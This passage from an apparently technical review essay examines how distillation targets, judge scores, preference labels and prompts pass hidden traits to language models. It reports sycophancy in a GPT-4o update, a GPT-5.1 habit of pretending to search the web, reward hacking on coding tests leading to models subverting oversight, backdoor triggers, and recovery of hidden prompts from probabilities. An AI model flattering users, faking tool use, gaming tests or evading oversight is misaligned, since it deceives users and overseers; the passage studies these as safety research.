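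Lu and colleagues measured success by the chance that a record from the training set scores higher than one from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. The average over 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming was 0.875. For one mathematics student, scoring records by the probability of the reference answer gave only 0.516, so the evidence of training was in how the student wrote rather than in an ability to recite the answer. Attackers who could see only text, not probabilities, still reached 0.66 to 0.85.

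Those students had larger teachers. A self-distilled student reached 0.699 after 100 steps, compared with 0.877 for a student with a larger teacher. LoRA lowered the figure for one mathematics student from 0.916 to 0.646, but also halved the student's accuracy gain from 5.0 points to 2.5. Limiting each record's influence on the LoRA updates and adding noise to the updates reduced the figure to chance and the accuracy gain to 1.7 points.

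These results do not separate the effect of the hidden answer from that of the question, which the student saw in training. Records outside the training set differ in both. For one student, the attack worked nearly as well without the reference answer in the attacker's prompt (0.880) as with it (0.916). A cleaner test would train two students on the same questions with different hidden answers, then try to identify which student had which answers.

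### Reconstructing the removed text

A reader can learn nothing from the student's questions about a system prompt that the developer chose independently of them. The student's first responses don't help either, because it writes them before any update, so they would be the same whatever the teacher had read. Later responses do change with training. In the invented example, more of them would open with "It", and a reader who compared them with the early ones might guess that something had discouraged flattery. Many prompts would have that effect, so the reader still wouldn't know the wording.

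A reference solution is easier to guess in one respect, since a reader can find the answer by solving the problem. But solving the problem does not show what the teacher read. In Zhang and colleagues' control, the teacher was given answers to other problems, so the reader would confidently reconstruct the correct answer when the teacher had seen a wrong one.

The teacher's probabilities reveal much more. Suppose the hidden text includes a note that the plan's budget omits rent. After "It leaves out", the student might give "rent" a probability of 0.02 and the teacher 0.90. The target gives "rent" that high probability even if the student writes "some costs" instead. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that next-token probabilities are often enough to recover a hidden prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025)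 combined probabilities from several positions and in one case raised the exact recovery rate from 17% to 60%. Recovering one of Zhang and colleagues' full reasoning traces word for word would probably be much harder, since they average 4,916 tokens.

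## Scores and preference labels as supervision

A judge that scores or ranks responses can pass its biases to the student, because its scores or rankings determine which of the student's own responses become more likely. This can happen even though the student never trains on text the judge wrote.

### How a group of scores becomes an update

GRPO gives each response an advantage $A_i$, the number of standard deviations its score is above or below its group's mean. To see what one update does, suppose a student can answer "Is my plan good?" in only four ways, gives each a probability of 0.25 and writes each one once. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a toy model of this kind, where every response has its own logit. With a group of four, one step changes each logit by $\eta A_i/4$. The table uses invented scores out of ten and a learning rate $\eta$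 of 0.4.

| Response | Opens with praise | Score | Advantage | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 8 | +1.63 | 0.293 |
| 2 | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0.249 |
| 3 | No | 5 | −0.82 | 0.229 |
| 4 | No | 5 | −0.82 | 0.229 |

The share of responses that open with praise rises from 50% to 54.2%. The judge may have given the first response an 8 for a useful remark about the budget, but praise becomes more common anyway. In a real language model, the same weights produce all responses, so the change can also spread to other prompts.

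Standardizing removes the scale of the differences between scores. If three responses score 6.00 and the fourth scores 6.01, their advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if three answers were wrong and one were right. When responses are otherwise tied, a tiny bias in the judge therefore affects the update as much as a large one would.

### Preference labels, hard and soft

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labelled pairs instead of scores. Let $y^+$ be the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, and let $p_0$ be the probabilities of the model before training. The loss is

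$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. Each step raises the log-probability of $y^+$ relative to that of $y^-$, with a strength proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$. This is one half at the start and shrinks as the student learns the preference. The label records only which response won, so 8 against 5 and 8 against 7.9 give the same update. Developers usually collect the pairs before training, whereas GRPO keeps drawing new responses from the changing student.

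A judge can also report a probability $P$ that the first response is better, which makes the preference label a soft target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -P\ln\sigma(m) - (1-P)\ln\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - P$, the same difference between output and target as in ordinary distillation. A hard label pushes $m$ up without limit, but with $P = 0.7$ the push stops at $m = 0.85$, where $\sigma(m)$ is also 0.7.

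Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used soft preference labels in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A feedback model read a conversation, a written principle and two possible responses, labelled A and B, and was asked to choose one. Its probabilities for the two letters became the targets for a preference model. Here $m$ is the difference between the preference model's scores for the two responses. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and the researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were well calibrated. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. The assistant then trained on the preference model's scores, so the feedback model's probabilities affected it only indirectly and did not appear in the text it trained on.

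### A judge that picks between number lists

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's choices can pass on a preference unrelated to the responses. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers, and a second copy of the same model acted as the judge. For each continuation, the researchers measured how much the log-likelihood the judge assigned to it rose when the system prompt said the judge loved cats, compared with a neutral prompt. They labelled the continuation with the largest rise as preferred and the one with the smallest rise as rejected.

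They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student trained on pairs that the judge had ranked under the neutral prompt alone. They then asked each student to pick a favourite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question. The table gives the change in the paper's preference score for the target animal, relative to the control. The last column is for a student fine-tuned instead on number lists written by a model biased towards the animal.

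| Animal | Judge's labels | Labels swapped | Biased model wrote the lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | +4.64 |

The first two columns are the stronger evidence, because those students trained on the same lists and differed only in which list of each pair was labeled the winner. For cats, the gap between the two columns is 13.34. Fine-tuning on only the preferred or only the rejected lists produced gaps of just 1.2 to 2.3.

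The judge chose a winner and a loser from five lists, which can be done in 20 ways, so its choice can carry up to 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per sample, which is true only of the label that says which of the two chosen lists won. The paper's error margins match the variation expected from 50 questions and do not cover variation between training runs, so the differences between animals may be partly luck. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect of fine-tuning for all three animals but weakened the effect of DPO.

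Results were much worse when the researchers asked the judge directly which of two lists better reflected its inner preferences and read its probabilities for the letters that stood for the lists. They counted how often the student with normal labels preferred the target animal more than the student with swapped labels did. Chance would be 50%. With the system prompt as the only source of bias, the rate was 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels pushed students the wrong way. A judge already fine-tuned to like the animal did better for lions and pandas (58% to 84%) but no better for cats. A judge's stated choice may not track the small likelihood differences that carried the preference in the main experiment.

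Subtracting the neutral score also makes the bias unusually easy to pass on, because it cancels everything the biased and neutral judges agree on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept this shared part in their own design, where they put it at 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect.

### A judge that scores every attempt

Kim and Choi trained two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO for 80 steps. Each student wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 4.27, in groups of eight lists. The judge was the student's own base model, which was given a preference for an animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the total log-likelihood that the judge assigned to the list. This resembles the per-token score in on-policy distillation, but it is summed over the list and omits the student's log-probability. Lists that broke the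 rules, such as by including an animal's name, got the lowest score in their group.

GRPO changes a student's preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's animal. To separate these, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs that shared starting weights and prompts. For example, one student's judge loved sloths and the other's loved lemurs. If $B$ is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 questions, then transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in $B$:

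$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

In one experiment with Llama and number lists, $B$ fell on average by 0.59 under the judge that preferred sloths and by 0.77 under the judge that preferred lemurs, so $S$ was +0.09. Because both students moved towards lemurs, someone who tested only the first student before and after training would have wrongly concluded that its judge preferred lemurs.

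Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 designs. They excluded two because the untrained student followed the rules for the list only 28.6% of the time, below the required 50%. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a false discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty such findings should be false.

| What the student wrote | Source of the judge's preference | Llama | Qwen |
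| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented words | Fine-tuning | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Invented words | System prompt | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Numbers | Fine-tuning | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Numbers | System prompt | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

All 17 went in the judge's direction. An eighteenth, at 5.6%, met the paper's looser criterion, and ten survived a correction that allows for any dependence between the designs. A failure in this table is weak evidence of no effect, because some designs had only eight pairs of students, including five of the six that used Llama, numbers and a fine-tuned judge.

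The effects were small. Kim and Choi give the example of $S = 0.035$, at which the ratio of the two names' likelihoods differs between the students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If one student were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would favour sloths by 51.7% to 48.3%. Across the established designs, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18.

Such shifts rarely changed what the students wrote. In twelve designs, the researchers sampled students' answers to questions about which animal they preferred. The choice of animal varied with the judge in two of these designs, where paired students differed by about 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and one of the two designs was not among those with established transfer.

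### Four stages between a judge and an answer

To explain why transfer succeeds in some designs and fails in others, Kim and Choi start from the first GRPO step. It changes the student's preference by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta\sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

where the sum is over the student's lists $c$. The factor $k(c)$ is the inner product of two gradients, that of the preference and that of the list's log-probability. If moving towards sloths makes a list more likely, then making that list more likely moves the student towards sloths. This is the same kind of overlap between gradients that let students of noise images learn digits. Subtracting one judge's update from the other's gives

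$$\Delta S \approx \eta\sum_c d(c)\,k(c), \qquad d(c) = \frac{A_{\text{sloth}}(c) - A_{\text{lemur}}(c)}{2}$$

Kim and Choi call the first stage emission. It requires scores to differ more between judges with different animals than between judges with the same animal, and they did in 45 of the 46 designs. With invented words, judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, judges were biased towards larger or smaller ones depending on their animal, but the direction of the bias was unrelated to the real animals' sizes.

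Much of this bias does not depend on liking the animal. Judges whose prompts said "You hate" the animal largely kept the same bias about number size. When the researchers trained students under differently worded judges in six designs, transfer occurred in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention of the animal. The transfer is therefore partly an effect of having a word in the judge's prompt. Conversely, some judges that had learned a preference from comparisons always naming both animals applied it correctly to new comparisons but did not pass it on to students in the three designs tested.

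The second stage, absorption, depends on the student. The judge must favour lists with a positive $k(c)$. Kim and Choi measure this by the correlation between $d$ and $k$ before training. When eight versions of the same judge scored the same lists, their average absorption correlated with later transfer at 0.49 across 35 designs. Changing only the random seed of a fine-tuned judge, with the same animals, could also change how much transferred.

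This stage explains why the choice of judge model matters. Scores from judges in the other model family and from judges with 8 billion parameters still reflected the judge's preferred animal, but they favoured different lists from those favoured by the student's own model. On the same lists, the score differences from these judges correlated with those from the student's own model at no more than 0.12. None of the designs with a judge from the other family showed established transfer, and neither did any of the 16 combinations tested with the larger judges. With soft targets, a preference for bears often passed between model families through the probability of the word "bear". Here the animal's name could not appear, so transfer required the judge and student to share incidental features of their weights.

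In the third stage, transfer, small updates have to add up over 80 steps while the student changes, and they do not always keep the same direction. In one design, the alignment between judge and student reversed partway through, yet the preference still transferred. The early measurements can therefore be used to rank designs but not to predict the outcome of an individual run, which emerged between steps 24 and 48.

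Kim and Choi also changed the reward directly in two designs. During training both judges scored every list, and the researchers split the score into the judges' average $c$ and half the difference between them, $s$:

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves the reward unchanged. Setting it to 0 eliminated the transfer, reducing $S$ by 0.107 in one design and 0.084 in the other. This was nearly guaranteed, because at $\alpha = 0$ both students of a pair train on the same reward and can differ only by chance, but it confirms that the judge's identity did not reach the student by any other route. The students still changed as much overall, and followed the rules for the lists as well, as they did with the normal reward, because the part that carried the preference was only a few percent of the reward's variance. Replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed values for each rank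 made no detectable difference to transfer, so the ranking was enough to carry the preference.

The last stage is a change in behaviour. Raising the probability of "sloth" inside a fixed sentence need not raise that of "Sloth" as the first word of an answer, because the two are different tokens. The design with Llama, numbers and sloths had twice as much transfer as the one with warblers, but only the warbler design shifted the probability of the capitalized form and changed the sampled choice.

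### Judges that like harsh, rude or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with system prompts that gave the two judges in each pair opposite preferences. For example, one judge was told "You love being harsh" and the other was told that it loved being gentle. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve designs had 40 pairs. The table gives the average transfer at the end of training, divided by its standard deviation across pairs. Bold marks statistically established results.

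| Judges | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rude or polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh or gentle | 0.07 | 0.10 | **0.95** | **0.62** |
| Persuasive or neutral | 0.10 | **0.51** | **0.42** | **−0.41** |

In four of the six established results, the students moved in the judge's direction, and in the other two they moved in the opposite direction. Both reversals occurred with Qwen and numbers, after the students had first moved in the judge's direction. The measurements made before training were a fairly good warning of transfer. The three designs with the lowest absorption never showed transfer, and the other nine all started in the direction that absorption predicted.

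The paper presents these results as a safety risk in standard GRPO. They are evidence that a judge's disposition can pass to students through scores on meaningless text, but they do not show that the students treated anyone harshly. The tests measured how likely each student was to describe itself as harsh, for example by completing "I am" after a question about its style. The researchers also worked out which description each student would choose, and these choices shifted by at most one percentage point. Askin and colleagues' students acquired most of their teachers' misalignment from probabilities, though that study used ordinary questions and larger models.

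These experiments also use the judge in an unusual way, taking its likelihood for the text as the reward. Developers normally ask a judge for a grade or a choice, often with written criteria. Magistrali and colleagues tried stated choices and failed, which suggests that ordinary judging may transmit less. Nobody has yet shown this kind of transfer from a judge that writes out a grade.

### Traits that spread without a biased judge

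The judge need not favour a trait for scores to spread it. In the group of four, praise became more common because it happened to occur in a response that scored well. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Let $s$ be 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $\omega$ be the response's new probability divided by its old one. Then the change in how common the trait is equals

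$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

with the covariance taken over responses drawn from the student before the update. In the example, $\omega$ is 1.171, 0.995, 0.917 and 0.917, which gives a covariance of 0.042, exactly the rise of 4.2 points. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

The equation holds by definition, so experiments can only test whether researchers can estimate its terms well from samples. Soubki and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, with three training runs per setting, then tested the students with wrong suggestions.

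| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- |
| No suggestion, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The sum of the estimated covariances over training came within 0.016 of the measured change. The reward in this experiment was accurate, and no judge favored agreement. Following the suggestion presumably earned points early on, when the student's own arithmetic was poor. This is close to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, although the paper treats the two as distinct.

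The equation accounts for changes after they happen but cannot forecast them. The researchers suggest measuring unwanted traits throughout training and penalizing them in the reward, but this approach requires knowing what to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a related framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Reward signals that changed deployed models

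The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

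A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If ratings get 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.2 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. In a group of only these two answers, standardizing would turn either lead into advantages of +1 and −1, so the update would reverse completely.

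OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had gone into the reward.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI also compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked,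 the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the responses containing those words.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the habit of mentioning goblins grew by almost the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded responses become fine-tuning text, so a preference in a score becomes a hard label. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's coding product needed an added instruction to limit mentions of goblins.

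GPT-5.1 also developed a more harmful habit: it used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by Jayjader, a commenter on the forum Lemmy, this came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking confirms the behaviour but not the cause. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls it a new form of reward hacking and finds that OpenAI would have discovered it before release if it had run the new model on a sample of real past conversations and audited the results. The habit persisted in GPT-5.4, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns.

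### Bias that readers can and cannot see

The habits of these deployed models were visible in their writing, but reading highly scored responses might not have been enough to catch them. A single mention of a goblin in a good answer looks like a stylistic choice. The reward's bias toward the word became clear only when OpenAI compared scores for responses with and without it. Flattery is easier to notice, but a reader also has to consider it a fault, and many of GPT-4o's test users apparently did not.

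The suggestion experiment is harder for a reader to interpret. When the suggestion is right, a student that follows it and one that does the arithmetic give the same letter and get the same score. Their written working might differ, but their final answers differ only when the suggestion is wrong.

A person reading Kim and Choi's lists would find nothing about the animal. A statistician could find that highly scored lists contain slightly larger numbers than the others, but that would not identify the animal, because several animals shift number size in the same direction, and a judge that hates an animal often produces the same pattern as one that loves it. The pattern is also faint because all the judges mostly reward how typical a list is, which affects the scores much more.

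No developer has publicly reported that a deployed model has this kind of bias, which people cannot detect by reading the model's outputs. But the GPT-4o and goblin investigations began because users or staff noticed strange text, and a preference hidden in the sizes of numbers would not prompt an investigation.

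## When the inputs decide: same targets, different prompts

Askin and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed the model that supplied the probabilities, so their swaps could show the influence of the targets but little of the inputs' influence. Other researchers have kept the training responses word for word and rewritten only the prompts. In several of these experiments, the prompt determined whether the model became broadly misaligned.

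### Insecure code with a legitimate reason

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning chat models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. As a control, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment.

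The hard labels in the two datasets are identical, so the difference must come from the prompts. Betley and colleagues suggested that a flaw implies malicious intent only when the user did not ask for it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers surrounded the same questions with phrases about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. In GPT-4o the class phrases had almost no effect (0.3%), so the legitimate reason seems to have prevented misalignment in GPT-4o but only partly hidden it in GPT-4.1.

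### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this control into a general method. Before fine-tuning, they add a system prompt that asks for the trait they do not want the model to learn. They leave the responses unchanged and remove the prompt when they test the model.

In the simplest example, the training data is mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on it learns to do both. If "You always speak in Spanish" is added to every training example, the model mostly learns to answer in English, often in capitals. If the added prompt mentions capitals instead, it learns to answer in Spanish and almost never uses capitals.

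The update rule derived earlier helps to explain this. Suppose the next word in a training answer is Spanish, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 without the system prompt and 0.95 with it (invented numbers). The hard label is 1 in both cases, so $q - p$ for that word is 0.98 without the prompt and 0.05 with it. The prompt already makes Spanish likely, which leaves little for the model to learn. The prompt does not make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those from training. Tan and colleagues give the same explanation in words, saying that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

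The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt, so they had learned the narrow habit with little of the broader misalignment.

Two further tests indicate that the prompt's meaning matters, not just its presence. A prompt about subtle errors in the model's code prevented most of the misalignment, while a placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not. In the other test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, though it had no such effect before the model learned the association. A matching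 test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, gave a weaker result. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a consistent earlier finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts that elicited a trait more strongly were also better at preventing the model from learning it.

### Permission to hack during reinforcement learning

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's production coding environments became broadly misaligned, cooperating with malicious actors and trying to subvert oversight. Dubiński and colleagues write that when a system prompt described hacking as acceptable during training, the models still hacked but showed 75% to 90% less misalignment. They add that Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, preventing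 the hacking and using varied safety training also worked in the same study. Safety training limited to chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

These runs isolate the effect of the inputs less well than the insecure-code control does, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so a new prompt changes them too. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the permission afterwards by rewriting the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuning on the result. The model remained misaligned, especially on agentic tasks. It had written those episodes without the permission, so its reasoning in them may not have fit the new prompts.

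Surprise is also a less convincing explanation here, because the models learn to hack either way. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the prompt interrupts an association the models learned in pretraining between hacking and being a bad assistant.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose test cases were wrong. They trained models with and without a prompt saying that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". In both conditions, models that learned to hack ended up doing it nearly 100% of the time. Those trained without the prompt became more misaligned, but those trained with it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

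They then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of hacking when asked about it, and defended that view in debate. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than reward-hacking models that had not been trained on the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). An inoculation prompt still helped these models, though one version worked unreliably. Approval of hacking learned in earlier training was therefore not a substitute for permission in the input alongside the rewarded behaviour.

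Not every attempt has reproduced these results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, reports open models that hacked consistently but became misaligned only inconsistently. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation brought no measurable benefit in that study. In the setting where prompts included hints about the hacks, even the most misaligned models averaged only 4% to 6.4% across the tests, so there was little misalignment to reduce.

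### Behaviour that returns with a similar prompt

Training with an inoculation prompt may teach a model a good deal that barely shows when the prompt is removed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Under some of them, up to 31% of its answers were misaligned. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misalignment back, although the same prompt did not make the original model misaligned.

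A more extreme experiment mixed 90 answers to personal questions that matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in some models.

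In that experiment, the model learned the persona from the targets and learned when to use it from the prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains which prompts bring a behaviour back. In Qwen2.5 models, the behaviour returned most strongly with prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is only correlational.

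Inoculation results in fewer misaligned replies when the model trains on its own text. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, repeating that prompt after training produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them under the same prompt, the figure was 11.6%. The update rule predicts a difference in this direction, because text a model has just written under a prompt is already probable under that prompt.

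### Correct outcomes that teach hacking

Removing a prompt can do the opposite of inoculation. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions, which made it more likely to hack.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong, so code could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a judge model and by hand. They then trained one copy of the model on these 146 examples with the system prompt included, and another on the same examples without it.

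The copy trained with the prompt hacked less than before, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind. Both had the same targets, all of which ended in an honest solution, so the prompt alone caused the opposite results.

The outcomes were correct, but the targets also included the reasoning before the code, which the model had generated under pressure to pass the tests. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. In one, the reasoning discusses working around the wrong expected results, but the code implements the correct logic. Such reasoning is less likely without the system prompt than with it, so training without the prompt has to make the model more likely to reason about tests in general, which sometimes leads to a hack on a new problem.

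The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Since the effect transferred between models, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that it isn't purely subliminal. They did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would test whether the reasoning causes the effect. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

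### Students that learned without a teacher

In distillation, a student can appear to inherit a behaviour from its teacher when it actually learned it from the training examples. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?* using backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The teacher models gave a fixed refusal when a request contained a rare string. The string came at the end of the request in some teachers' training data and at a random position in others'.

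For each teacher, they compared up to three students, all trained on the same 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. One student learned from the teacher's responses and probabilities, and a second from the responses alone. The third had no teacher and trained on human-written responses to the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the other 150.

A student might refuse after any odd string, so counting refusals is not enough. Sumit and colleagues measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the exact string, $A$, minus the average rate with six other strings of the same length, $C_1$ to $C_6$:

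$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

A value of 1 means the student always refuses after the exact string and never after the others. Only two of the six settings include text-only students.

| Model family and position of the string | No teacher | Teacher's text only | Text and probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, at the end | 0.886 | – | 0.910 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.771 | – | 0.805 |
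| Qwen, at the end | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
| Llama, random position | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.098 | – | 0.537 |
| Qwen, random position | −0.012 | – | −0.026 |

When the string came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned almost everything from the 150 examples, and a teacher added little. A researcher who compared only the teacher with the distilled student would have credited the teacher. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did need a teacher, but the teacher's text alone closed 77% of the gap between no teacher and full distillation.

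Even that 77% may not have come from information about the string in the teacher's text. The text-only student and the student without a teacher were trained on the same refusal for the 150 prompts, so their training data differed only in the 2,850 ordinary responses. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds text from a model in its own family easier to fit than human writing, leaving more capacity for the few unusual examples. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human text. They did not test this explanation by rewriting the human responses in the teacher's style.

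The probabilities mattered more when the position varied. In Gemma, full distillation raised selectivity from 0.098 to 0.537. There were no text-only students for that setting, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the probabilities rather than the text.

The students' inputs also determined where the string worked. Gemma teachers trained with the string at the end refused 44% to 89% of requests that had it in the middle. Their distilled students, whose training inputs had the string only at the end, refused just 10% to 14% of requests with it in the middle, but 85% to 88% of requests with it at the end.

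When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the string, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family, although these students received the teacher's probabilities. On a request without the string, a teacher with this backdoor gives almost the same probabilities as one without it, so its targets contain almost no trace of the refusal. The students also came from different base models than their teachers, which makes subliminal transfer less likely. The conditional habit of answering in French passed through number lists between models with the same base.

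These results concern one string, one refusal and models of at most 4 billion parameters. They also don't show that inputs alone can teach a behaviour, since the student trained without a teacher's soft targets still had the refusal as a hard label.

### Why "inputs or targets" can be a false choice

A model learns a mapping from inputs to outputs, so what an example teaches depends on the combination of its input and target. In the update $\eta\,J(x)^\top(q-p)$, the input affects $J$ and $p$, and usually also $q$ when a teacher supplies the target probabilities.

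The invented system prompt from earlier, which tells the model to mention problems before praising anything, makes this concrete. It raises the probability of opening with "It" from 0.30 to 0.70. If teacher and student are the same model, the first update depends on which of them receives the prompt:

| Who receives the system prompt | Target for "It" | Student's output for "It" | $q-p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
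| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
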